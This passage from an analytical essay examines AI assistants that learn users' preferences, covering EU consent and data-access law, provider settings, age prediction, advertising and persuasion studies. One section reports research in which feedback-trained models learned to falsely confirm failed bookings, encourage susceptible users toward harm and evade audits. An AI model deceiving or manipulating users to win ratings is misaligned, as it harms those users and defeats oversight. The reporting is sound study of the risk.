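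None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although Germany's reported objections were mainly about other parts of the package. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. Its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

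### Agreeing to what nobody can list

Suppose the company does ask Mara whether the assistant may learn from her chats to understand her better, and she taps "yes". She has agreed to the learning, but neither she nor anybody at the company knows what the assistant will infer about her.

Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, argue that this problem is built into the analysis of large datasets. Companies value such analysis because it finds unexpected patterns, so no notice written beforehand can describe the results. Better drafting won't fix this, because a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and few people would read or understand one that included them all.

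Yet people often consent to things without knowing how they will turn out. A patient may agree to exploratory surgery, and donors give blood to medical collections for studies that nobody has designed yet. If these people can consent, ignorance of the result alone can't make Mara's consent worthless.

The difference lies in the other protections that accompany consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum draw on the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who see informed consent as a waiver. By signing a form, a patient permits a surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault, but all the surgeon's other duties remain in force. The patient can reasonably sign without understanding every detail because training, licensing and professional ethics limit what the surgeon may do. Far fewer such limits apply when Mara taps "yes", so she depends almost entirely on her consent to protect her.

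On this view, Mara can consent to a kind of conclusion and a use for it without knowing the conclusion. She could agree that the assistant may learn what tone she likes and use this to phrase its answers. The assistant stays within that agreement whether it finds that she likes blunt answers or gentle ones. It goes beyond the agreement if it notes that she "cares more about honesty than comfort" or uses her taste in tone to guess her politics. If she agreed to whatever the assistant might find, she wouldn't know which protections she was giving up.

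The company could instead ask about each conclusion as it arises. This would work well for conclusions about tone, though it would be a little tedious. It comes too late for sensitive conclusions, because the system can't ask Mara whether it may conclude that she is lonely without having already concluded it. She could still stop the company from storing or using the conclusion, but on Rumbold and Wilson's view the deduction itself may already have infringed her right to privacy.

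### Other people's consent

Mara's consent also matters less than it seems, because the company can learn about her from people who did consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority. They cite a study of Facebook users in which researchers could infer some traits of people who hadn't disclosed them when as few as 20% of users had.

In the example of Mara's politics, her refusal would change little. Suppose 5,000 users of the blunt type have mentioned their views on tax, and 3,000 of them, or 60%, support lower taxes. If Mara was one of the 3,000 and withdrew her data, the share would fall to 2,999 out of 4,999, or 59.99%. The pattern would be just as useful for guessing the views of anyone who picks blunt drafts, including Mara.

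She can protect herself only by stopping the company from applying the pattern to her. Even then, her refusal may be informative. Imagine that 10% of users have a health problem they want to hide, and that 60% of them refuse to be profiled, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among those who refuse, the share with such a problem is

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

A company that knew these figures could draw a conclusion about Mara from her refusal to consent. She can't prevent this by withholding consent, though the law can forbid it.

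It seems right that nobody has a right to veto what others reveal about themselves, and that medicine would be impossible if patients could forbid doctors to learn from other patients. So strangers' consent can justify learning a pattern from their data, but using that pattern on Mara needs a separate justification, which their consent can't provide.

### Consent that counts for less

In *Murky Consent*, Daniel Solove (2024) accepts that most consent to the use of data is a fiction and doubts that the law can make it real. People lack the time and expertise to judge the risks, and asking them more often makes matters worse. But he doesn't want to abolish consent, because regulators would then have to make all these choices for people who value different things.

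Solove proposes that weak consent should justify less. A company that obtained it would get limited permission and would still have duties to ask properly, respect the person's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and not create unreasonable risks. Mara's "yes" would then allow the assistant to adapt its tone, but wouldn't allow the company to sell a list of anxious people who can't sleep, even if the terms she accepted had mentioned such sales.

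This fits preference learning better than a simple choice between valid and invalid consent, because Mara's agreement means something but isn't fully informed. But somebody has to decide what counts as loyalty or an unreasonable risk. European law already requires similar judgements when a company relies on legitimate interest, since the balancing test covers people's expectations and the effects on them. If consent justifies so little by itself, consent and legitimate interest are more alike than they look, and the choice between them matters less than how strictly regulators enforce the limits.

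### The settings people actually get

In practice, users mostly decide what an assistant may learn about them by leaving its settings alone. The four largest American providers set theirs differently in 2025:

| | Training on consumers' chats | Remembering the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On unless the user turns it off | Generally on, but free users in Europe had to turn on learning from past chats themselves |
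| Anthropic | The user decides, on a screen with the switch already set to "on" | Optional |
| Google | On for adults unless they turn off the saving of activity | On by default where available |
| Meta | On in the EU unless the user objects | Saves details that users can delete |

Under the GDPR, leaving on a setting that is on by default doesn't count as consent, however easy the setting is to turn off. A company that uses such a setting in Europe needs another legal basis, which for training will usually be legitimate interest. The law seems to affect what companies offer. When OpenAI extended its chat-history memory to free users in June 2025, it asked Europeans to opt in, but upgraded users elsewhere automatically if they already had memory on.

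From autumn 2025, one tap on Anthropic's screen allowed the company both to train on a user's chats and to keep them for up to five years, instead of the usual 30 days. Someone might well be happy to help improve a model but not want the company to keep her late-night chats for that long.

Meta gave its users less choice about another use. In December 2025 it began using conversations with its assistant to personalise adverts and posts in most countries, excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea, and users could not opt out. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to target adverts.

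The separate switches for training and memory are easy to confuse. If Mara turns off training, the assistant can still build a profile of her and use it in every answer. If she turns off memory with training still on, the assistant stops adapting to her from one chat to the next, but the company can still use her messages to improve a model for everybody. Somebody who minds being profiled has more reason to worry about memory, especially since ChatGPT, rather than the user, initiated 96% of the notes that Dash and colleagues examined.

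Neither switch lets Mara specify what kinds of conclusion she would accept. If she wants an assistant to learn that she prefers blunt answers, she generally has to turn on a memory that may also record information about her health, fears and family.

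## Can a person see, correct and contest what was inferred?

Since Mara can't specify in advance what the assistant may conclude about her, she has to deal with its conclusions afterwards. The GDPR gives her rights to see the data a company holds about her, correct them, have them erased, object to their use and, in some cases, have a person review a decision. People need access to their data to use most of the other rights, according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling on credit scores.

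Article 15 entitles Mara to ask whether the company is using data about her and, if so, to get a copy of it. The copy should include what the company concluded about her as well as what she typed. In the same ruling, the Court indicated that a customer could obtain the credit profile an agency had generated about her.

### Are the company's conclusions Mara's data?

The company might reply that, although the messages are Mara's, it owns the conclusions it drew from them. A similar argument succeeded in the CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014). Three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer lists an applicant's details and gives a legal analysis of whether the applicant qualifies. The immigration service had stopped releasing minutes on request in 2009, partly because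 of the workload and partly because officers had begun to write down less of what they thought.

The Court held that the applicant's details were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It saw the analysis as information about how the authority had applied the law, not about the applicant. It also reasoned that people have a right of access so that they can check their data and have errors corrected, which an applicant can't do with a legal analysis. The law professor Douwe Korff (2014) called this restriction wrong and contrary to the purpose of data protection.

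Three years later the CJEU took a broader view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the case of the trainee accountant who wanted his exam script. It held that personal data include opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The examiner's comments were linked to the candidate in all three ways. They gave an opinion of his work, were meant to evaluate him, and could affect his chances of entering the profession. They were the candidate's personal data even though they were also information about the examiner.

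In YS, the Court concluded that the analysis wasn't personal data partly because applicants couldn't correct it. In Nowak, it said instead that whether something is personal data can't depend on the rights that follow from calling it that.

Nowak didn't overrule YS, and the two are compatible if they differ because the officer's analysis in YS was about the law, while the examiner's comments in Nowak were about the candidate. "Cares more about honesty than comfort" describes Mara, so it belongs with the examiner's comments. A company could try to avoid that result by storing an instruction instead, such as "keep answers short", and arguing that it describes the assistant. But the company wrote the instruction because of what it had inferred about Mara, and the instruction changes what she reads. Under Nowak, either that purpose or that effect should be enough to make it her personal data.

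Under YS, the authority could also provide a full, intelligible summary instead of the original document. The case was decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, but even then a summary had to be complete. ChatGPT's memory summary may leave details out, so it can't replace a proper answer to an access request.

### Can the company refuse to answer?

A company may refuse an "excessive" request, or charge for it. In the Brillen Rottler case, a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing online reports that he regularly joined newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He claimed at least €1,000 in compensation from the optician.

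According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), even a first request can be abusive. The company has to prove that the person made it to manufacture a claim for compensation, rather than to find out about the processing and check that it is lawful. A public record of similar requests and claims can count as evidence. If a company wrongly refuses a request, the person can still get compensation, but has to show actual damage.

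The ruling shouldn't affect Mara, because she is using the right for its intended purpose, to find out what the assistant has concluded about her. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) stresses that companies must still judge each request on its facts. It also describes a proposal in the Digital Omnibus that would let a company refuse a request if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data, which would make refusal easier. In February 2026 the EU's data protection regulators recommended keeping the current burden of proof and requiring evidence of abusive intent.

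That wording could affect research. The 80 people who gave Dash and colleagues their ChatGPT histories used the right of access to help with a study, and a company might argue that their requests had nothing to do with data protection. Without those requests, outsiders would know much less about what ChatGPT records.

### Correcting, erasing and objecting

If Mara finds mistakes in the copy, she can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed under Article 16, if necessary by adding a statement of her own.

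Some mistakes are easy to correct because the user knows the truth and only has to find the saved note. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks an assistant to recommend a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The assistant wrongly concludes that the user can eat gluten again and saves this, and the error affects its later recommendations.

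Mara has less power over the log itself. The wrong answers in Nowak had to stand, though the Court said a candidate may be able to correct the record if someone has mixed up the scripts. Likewise, Mara can't have the log changed to show that she picked gentle drafts, but she can insist that the company stop treating her partner's messages as hers.

The company may want proof. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026) summarises Deldits, a 2025 case about an official record of someone's gender identity. The CJEU held that the authority had to correct the record if the person showed it was inaccurate. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery. With the note about honesty, though, it is hard to think of any evidence except Mara's word and the log the company has already used. Article 18 lets her require the company to stop using the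 note until it has checked whether the note is accurate.

Mara may prefer to have the note erased. Article 17 allows this when, for example, the company no longer needs the data or she withdraws the consent it relied on. In Nowak, the Court suggested that a candidate could have his script destroyed once nobody could challenge the result. By the same reasoning, a note about stress in a job she has left should probably be erased.

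But deleting a note doesn't delete the messages it was inferred from. If a background process reads Mara's past chats, it may write the same note again. To prevent this by deletion alone, she would have to delete those messages too, including ones she wants to keep.

The right to object in Article 21 is more useful here because it applies to the inferring as well as the stored result, but it depends on the company's legal basis. Mara can object if the company relies on legitimate interest, and she can withdraw her consent if the company relies on that. If the company claims that its contract with her requires the inference, she can do neither and has to argue that the inference was never necessary.

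### Asking for a person and a reason

Article 22(3) gives people the right to have a person step in and to contest the result, but only for the automated decisions with serious effects that Article 22 covers. These rights wouldn't help Mara against a blunt answer, but they probably would against the recruiter who rejects her because of a score. To contest that rejection, she would need to know how the score was produced.

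Dun & Bradstreet Austria is the leading case on what a person should be told about an automated assessment of them. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency that made the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested, if anything, that her credit was good.

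An expert for the Vienna court thought that she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result. The CJEU instead required the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could tell which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency also could not use the complexity of its method as an excuse.

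The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In the example with two types of user, the company could show Mara this:

| Her three choices | Estimate that she is the blunt type |
|---|---|
| Three blunt | 89% |
| Two blunt, one gentle | 57% |
| One blunt, two gentle | 18% |

She could see from this table that the estimate is based on very little evidence, which might not have been clear to her from the formula. The company can produce such a table even if it stores only a user vector, by changing one choice and rerunning the system. This is harder for a note a language model wrote from three months of messages, because no single message is the obvious one to change, and the model might word the note differently on a second run even if the messages stayed the same.

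According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

When the assistant gives Mara ordinary advice, the GDPR guarantees her a copy of the note, but it is unclear whether she is also entitled to an explanation of it. Article 15 requires information about the logic involved "at least" for Article 22 decisions, and does not specify whether other profiling ever requires it.

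### What each way of storing a profile allows

How much these rights achieve in practice depends on the form of the profile:

| What the company holds | What a copy would show Mara | Can she correct it? | What would deleting it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about her | The conclusion in words | Yes, by rewriting it | Remove it until the system infers it again |
| A user vector | A list of numbers | Only by changing the choices behind it | Reset it until the system recalculates it |
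| Weights of her own | A file she can't interpret | Hardly | Return her to the model everybody uses |
| Nothing after the conversation | The log, if the company keeps one | There is nothing to correct | Nothing, unless she deletes the log as well |

The company could export Mara's vector in seconds, but this probably wouldn't satisfy the law. The GDPR requires an answer that she can understand, and if a bare algorithm doesn't count as an intelligible explanation, a few hundred unlabelled numbers are unlikely to count as an intelligible copy of her data. The company could have a model describe in words what the vector predicts. But that description would itself be an inference and might be wrong. It might also make explicit a political leaning that had been implicit.

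Loomba and Leong point out that assistants usually keep their memories in ordinary storage that a company can search, unlike what a model has learned in training. An adapter for Mara falls between the two. The company can easily delete it because it is a separate file under her account, but nobody can open it and change the part about honesty.

An assistant that infers a user's preferences afresh in each conversation has no record to correct, which can leave the user worse off than a stored note would. Mara can tell it on Monday that she isn't in a hurry, and on Tuesday it may conclude from her short messages that she is. To prevent this, the company would have to store her correction, and so start keeping a profile of her.

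### Letting users see and change the guesses

An early prototype, TalkTuner, let users see and change even guesses that a model never writes down. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it on a version of Llama 2 and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. A panel beside the conversation showed the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each.

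The researchers first had language models generate 13,900 conversations with imaginary users whose traits they had specified. They then trained a probe for each category, such as "older adult". A probe is a simple formula that reads the numbers inside the model (*x*) as it processes a conversation:

probability of the category = σ(*θ* · *x*)

Here *θ* is a list of weights the probe learns, and σ is the same function that turns rewards into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The probes were right at least 94% of the time on artificial conversations not used to train them. To change a guess, the system replaces *x* with *x* + *N*·*v*, where *v* is the chosen direction and *N* sets how far to move *x* in that direction. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct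 flights.

Nineteen people then used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the guesses, and seven worried about privacy. Yet participants strongly wanted to be able to see the guesses and use the controls. One said of the model's picture of her, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". The controls also exposed differences in treatment that participants could hardly have noticed otherwise. When a man who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary set his status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A woman got better answers after telling the system she was a man, and said this made her sad.

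The participants were a small group, mostly from science and technology, and the panel showed only four traits, all of which they could check against facts they knew. It isn't clear that they could have judged a guess about their values as easily. But TalkTuner also let users pin a trait so that the chatbot would keep to it whatever the conversation suggested, which Mara would find useful.

### An appeal against a guess about age

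OpenAI makes a behavioural inference on a far larger scale, and users can appeal it. Since January 2026, the company has been estimating whether ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people discuss. If the system isn't confident, OpenAI applies the under-18 settings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August these settings became a separate version of the product, in which the chatbot must not use romantic language or call itself a friend.

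Mara could easily end up in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults, including some paying subscribers, who had been put in it, and suggested that new accounts and late-night use may make this more likely. Mara has been using her assistant for three months, often at one in the morning.

If ChatGPT moved Mara out of the adult version, she would get an email and a prompt to verify her age. She could do so with a selfie or identity document through Persona, an outside company that deletes the material within seven days. OpenAI would then stop predicting her age. This is a much better appeal than she has against a note about her values, because she is told the conclusion, can see it in her settings, and has to correct it only once.

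An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor has to hand over more personal data to correct a guess she never asked for. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI's admission that this is "a privacy compromise for adults", though one it considers worthwhile. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who said they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

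The route is also open to fewer people than OpenAI first suggested. In January it promised that people placed in the wrong group would always have a fast, simple way to leave it. According to its current help page, verification isn't available for every account, although adults whose group changed after an updated prediction can verify at any time.

Errors in the other direction are harder to fix, because few teenagers will appeal against being treated as adults. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so at that rate about 12 million would get the adult version. The 12% figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since. Even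 so, appeals correct only the mistakes that people mind, and Mara would probably not contest a profile that wrongly described her as unusually wise.

The error rate for adults matters too, because there are so many of them. Suppose that one user in ten is a minor, and that the system correctly identifies 88% of minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors (an invented figure). Out of 1,000 users, it would put 88 minors and 45 adults in teen mode, so about a third of the people in teen mode would have grounds for appeal.

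### When Mara and her log disagree

No document can prove what Mara values in the way a passport can prove her age. Suppose the assistant notes that she "puts work before family". She deletes the note and writes that her family comes first. Over the next month she asks for help with three extra projects and cancels two Sundays with her mother, and the assistant writes the note again.

The inference from the log could be right. If Mara never put her family first in anything she did, it would be odd to insist that she valued it most, and a good friend might tell her so.

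But the log is weak evidence on this question. Mara asks for help with spreadsheets but not with phoning her mother, so the assistant sees far more of her work than of her family life. Her rejection of the note is also evidence, of a kind more logging can't supply, because what someone values depends partly on what she endorses when she thinks about it. She could still be mistaken, but the company can't justifiably declare that she is.

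The record "Asked for help with three extra projects in October" is accurate, and Mara has no right to have it changed. "Says that her family comes first" is accurate too. The company can keep both and drop the conclusion that goes beyond them. The first record is probably the better guide for predicting whether she will accept a fourth project. But if she asks whether she *should* accept it, the assistant ought to start from what she says matters to her, and can point out that her recent choices don't fit it.

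If the assistant wrongly takes Mara at her word, she gets advice that suits the person she would like to be, and she can ignore it. But if the assistant wrongly trusts the log, it may keep helping her take on work, and each project she accepts will look like further proof that the note was right.

A system shouldn't always take people at their word. A fifteen-year-old who claims to be twenty shouldn't get the adult version just because she asks, and an assistant shouldn't help someone drink more because he denies having a problem. The reason for overriding what they say is the risk of serious harm, not that the system understands their values better than they do. Nothing in Mara's extra projects poses a comparable risk.

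If a company accepts Mara's answer, it still has to keep a record of it, or the background process will draw the same conclusion from the same messages. The record would be something like "do not infer that she puts work before family", and anyone who read it would learn what the assistant had concluded and that she had objected.

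## Does it matter whom the profile serves?

A company that honours Mara's correction learns even more about her. A defender of preference learning would say she has no reason to mind, because the company, unlike a lender or an advertiser, uses what it knows to help her.

This argument plausibly explains why people object to profiling. They fear exposure mainly because someone may exploit what they hide, and they want to be asked for consent because they would refuse some uses. They want to contest decisions mainly when those decisions go against them, as when a bank refuses a loan. Each of these worries is weaker if a profile only ever helps the person it describes.

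Good intentions don't remove the worries entirely. A doctor who secretly tested a patient's blood for drugs to treat her better would still wrong her. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, argues that influencing someone may be acceptable if the influence serves her own goals, is transparent and leaves her room to refuse. An assistant that hides its notes about Mara isn't transparent, however much the notes help her. And whether it serves her goals depends on more than its designers' intentions.

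### A second use for the same log

In most countries outside the EU, Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to choose which adverts and posts to show them. For example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or adverts for boots (Meta, 2025). Meta presents this as a small step, since it already infers an interest in hiking when somebody likes a page about it.

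According to Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the new policy covers people's prompts, the AI's responses, the actions they request, the feedback they give and what other people tell the AI about them. Preference learning uses feedback, so the same policy covers both a rating someone gives to get better answers and a remark about hiking boots. Meta also uses data from its other products for the content and adverts within its AI features, as Naidu notes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025).

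Meta's promise not to base adverts on conversations about health, religion and similar subjects follows the GDPR's list of sensitive data fairly closely. But Meta's list doesn't include loneliness or trouble at work. The promise also doesn't mention sensitive traits that a system might infer from conversations about other subjects.

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT to some adults in the United States on 9 February 2026, less than two years after ChatGPT's first memory system (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). In August it announced an expansion to 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). OpenAI reported that by the end of that month adverts were bringing in $1 billion a year at the current rate (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

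OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the current terms. Only people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see adverts. The system that picks the adverts can use the current conversation and basic details such as general location and language. If a user has personalised adverts switched on, it can also use her reactions to earlier adverts, her past chats and ChatGPT's memory of her.

OpenAI says that adverts are labelled, appear separately from the answers and do not influence them. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not users' chats or memories. Adverts can't appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Users can switch personalisation off, and those on the free plan can avoid adverts if they accept fewer messages and features.

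OpenAI launched adverts without personalisation in the EU and a few neighbouring countries. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reports that the system would at first pick adverts by context instead of behaviour. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI has promised to ask users to opt in before personalised adverts begin. If Mara used ChatGPT's free plan there, she would see adverts matched to her question and not her profile, at least until she opted in to personalised ones.

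By contrast, if an American with the same log has personalised adverts switched on, the notes ChatGPT wrote about her to improve its answers can also help to choose her adverts. OpenAI tells marketers that people explain to ChatGPT "what matters to them", and that adverts can reflect their "broader interests and preferences" where settings allow. Methods for personalised alignment are meant to learn the same things about users.

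None of this shows that anyone was harmed, and a hiker may be glad to hear about boots. But a company can build a profile to help someone and later use it, unchanged, for a second purpose.

### How European law limits new purposes

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. Article 6(4) lists what a company must consider if it wants to use data for a new purpose without consent or a law that permits it. Suppose the company behind Mara's assistant wanted to use its notes about her to choose adverts:

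| What the company must consider | Mara's case |
|---|---|
| The link between the old purpose and the new one | Weak, since giving advice and selling things are different activities |
| How it collected the data, and its relationship with her | In private, from someone asking for help |
| The kind of data | Some of the notes concern her health |
| The possible consequences for her | Sales pressure that fits her worries |
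| Safeguards | Good, if advertisers never see the notes |

Only the last of these helps the company, so it would almost certainly have to ask for Mara's consent.

Purpose limitation is less useful against a company that announces both purposes at the start. If the company tells Mara on her first day that it will use her chats to improve its answers and to choose adverts, it hasn't changed its purpose by doing both. It still needs a legal basis for the adverts, which will usually be consent, since the Court rejected legitimate interest in its ruling on Facebook.

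A stricter rule applies to sensitive data. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, forbids online platforms to show people adverts based on profiling that uses special category data. It uses the GDPR's definitions of "profiling" and "special category data" but leaves out the GDPR's exception for explicit consent. A platform therefore can't use Mara's insomnia to target an advert at her even if she agrees.

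The CJEU interprets special category data broadly, so the ban also covers inferred traits. In an analysis on Mondaq, written after a ruling about a Romanian classified-ads site, a law firm warns that ordinary targeting categories, such as interests and audience segments, can reveal someone's health, politics or sexual orientation. If the ban covers such a category, a platform can't avoid the ban by relabelling the category as an interest.

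However, the ban may not apply to assistants. It covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. Facebook's feed clearly fits that definition, but nobody publishes Mara's conversation with her assistant, so an advert beneath it may fall outside Article 26(3). Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) described regulators' approach to adverts in chatbots as unclear.

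The ban also allows adverts that don't rely on a profile. In Help Net Security's example, someone asks ChatGPT for help choosing a mattress and sees an advert beside the answer. Mara might ask because she sleeps badly, but a company can sell her a mattress without knowing that.

### Pleasing users and helping them

If the company sells no adverts and only wants satisfied users, it might train its assistant on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings show whether an answer pleased someone, which is not always the same as whether it helped her.

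Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested where such training can lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to earn good ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the model's booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when told. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another, it played a therapist to users tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When users gave good ratings for encouragement, the model learned to encourage them to act on those temptations.

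The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users susceptible in this way. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users while giving sensible advice to nearly everyone else. It could do this even when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

A simplified calculation shows why. Say that good advice earns one point from an ordinary user and none from a susceptible one, and that harmful encouragement does the reverse:

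| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Advises everyone well | 0.98 |
| Tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards | 1.00 |

Training that maximises the average score favours the last row, and a detailed user profile makes it easier to tell the groups apart. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses. They expect the problem to be worse with a separate adapter for each user.

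Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. At that rate, an auditor who tried the model with 50 random users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no susceptible users. Removing harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to replace false confirmations with subtler attempts to discourage people from booking.

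When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Even so, the result matters for the defence of preference learning, because it shows that a company couldn't rely on its assistant's claim to be acting in Mara's interests.

The experiment involved no real people, and the models are now old. The researchers repeated it with other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but they chose settings where they expected trouble. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users rewards bad advice, and it is easy to believe that such a minority exists.

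Later evidence from real users supports part of the finding. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which flattering advice made people less inclined to behave considerately in personal conflicts and, over time, less satisfied with human company. This evidence concerns flattery in general and doesn't show a commercial assistant singling out its most susceptible users, which is the more worrying part of Williams and colleagues' finding.

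### Does a profile make someone easier to persuade?

How useful Mara's profile would be to a company selling sleeping pills depends on how much more persuasive an AI becomes when it has personal information. Such information has often made less difference than people feared.

The largest test is in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which were set up to change their minds. Some models were given the person's opinion and her reasons for it, and some were also trained on facts such as age and party. On a 100-point scale, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point.

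By comparison, a model that simply tried to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one that concentrated on giving information moved them by 10.6. Emphasising information added about five times as much as personalisation did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also links AI's advantage over human persuaders to conversations full of information. A company that wants to persuade Mara may be more successful if it gives her many facts about its pills than if it uses a profile of her.

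Personalisation can even make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to judge an invented city's flood-defence budget. The participants read the experts' advice, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Some assistants explained their arguments through the person's job or hobbies. When the tone was neutral, personalising the arguments reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about seven points out of 100. The personalised answers were also longer and easier to read, and the reduction was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for these differences.

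Personalisation had no detectable effect on people's decisions. More than half of those who had approved the experts' budget later rejected it, whichever assistant they talked to. Yazan and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies credited personalisation with effects that an ordinary chatbot would also have had.

Other experiments do find an effect. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people ten cents to keep or donate and showed them charity appeals tailored by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailored appeals had an advantage in the second of two experiments. In the first, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse, so a persuader with an inaccurate profile may do better without one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found with a 2024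 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

The conflict may come from the kind of information the models had. Teeny and Matz, as summarised by Yazan and colleagues, argue that tailoring to a trait works only if the person cares about that trait, so personality and moral outlook are more useful than demographics. If they are right, the values that personalised alignment tries to learn are more useful to a persuader than Mara's age and job title.

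These experiments are also weak evidence about how persuasive a model could be with a long log of someone's behaviour. The models in the tests by Hackenburg, Yazan and Caffier and their colleagues used opinions, demographics or hobbies that people had stated. They did not have three months of private messages, and could not wait until one in the morning, when a user like Mara is tired, to recommend a pill. We shouldn't assume that such knowledge makes a large difference, but the small effects found so far don't rule it out.

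### Five days of personalised advice

Most persuasion experiments last a single conversation, but Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot started afresh each day. In the second, it had summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In the third, it had a description of the person that a language model had written from their answers to a long survey about their life and personality.

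In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't detectably speed up these changes. Nor did it make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from an AI in a test at the end, or to regret what they had shared.

On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the difference may come from the wording of its instructions.

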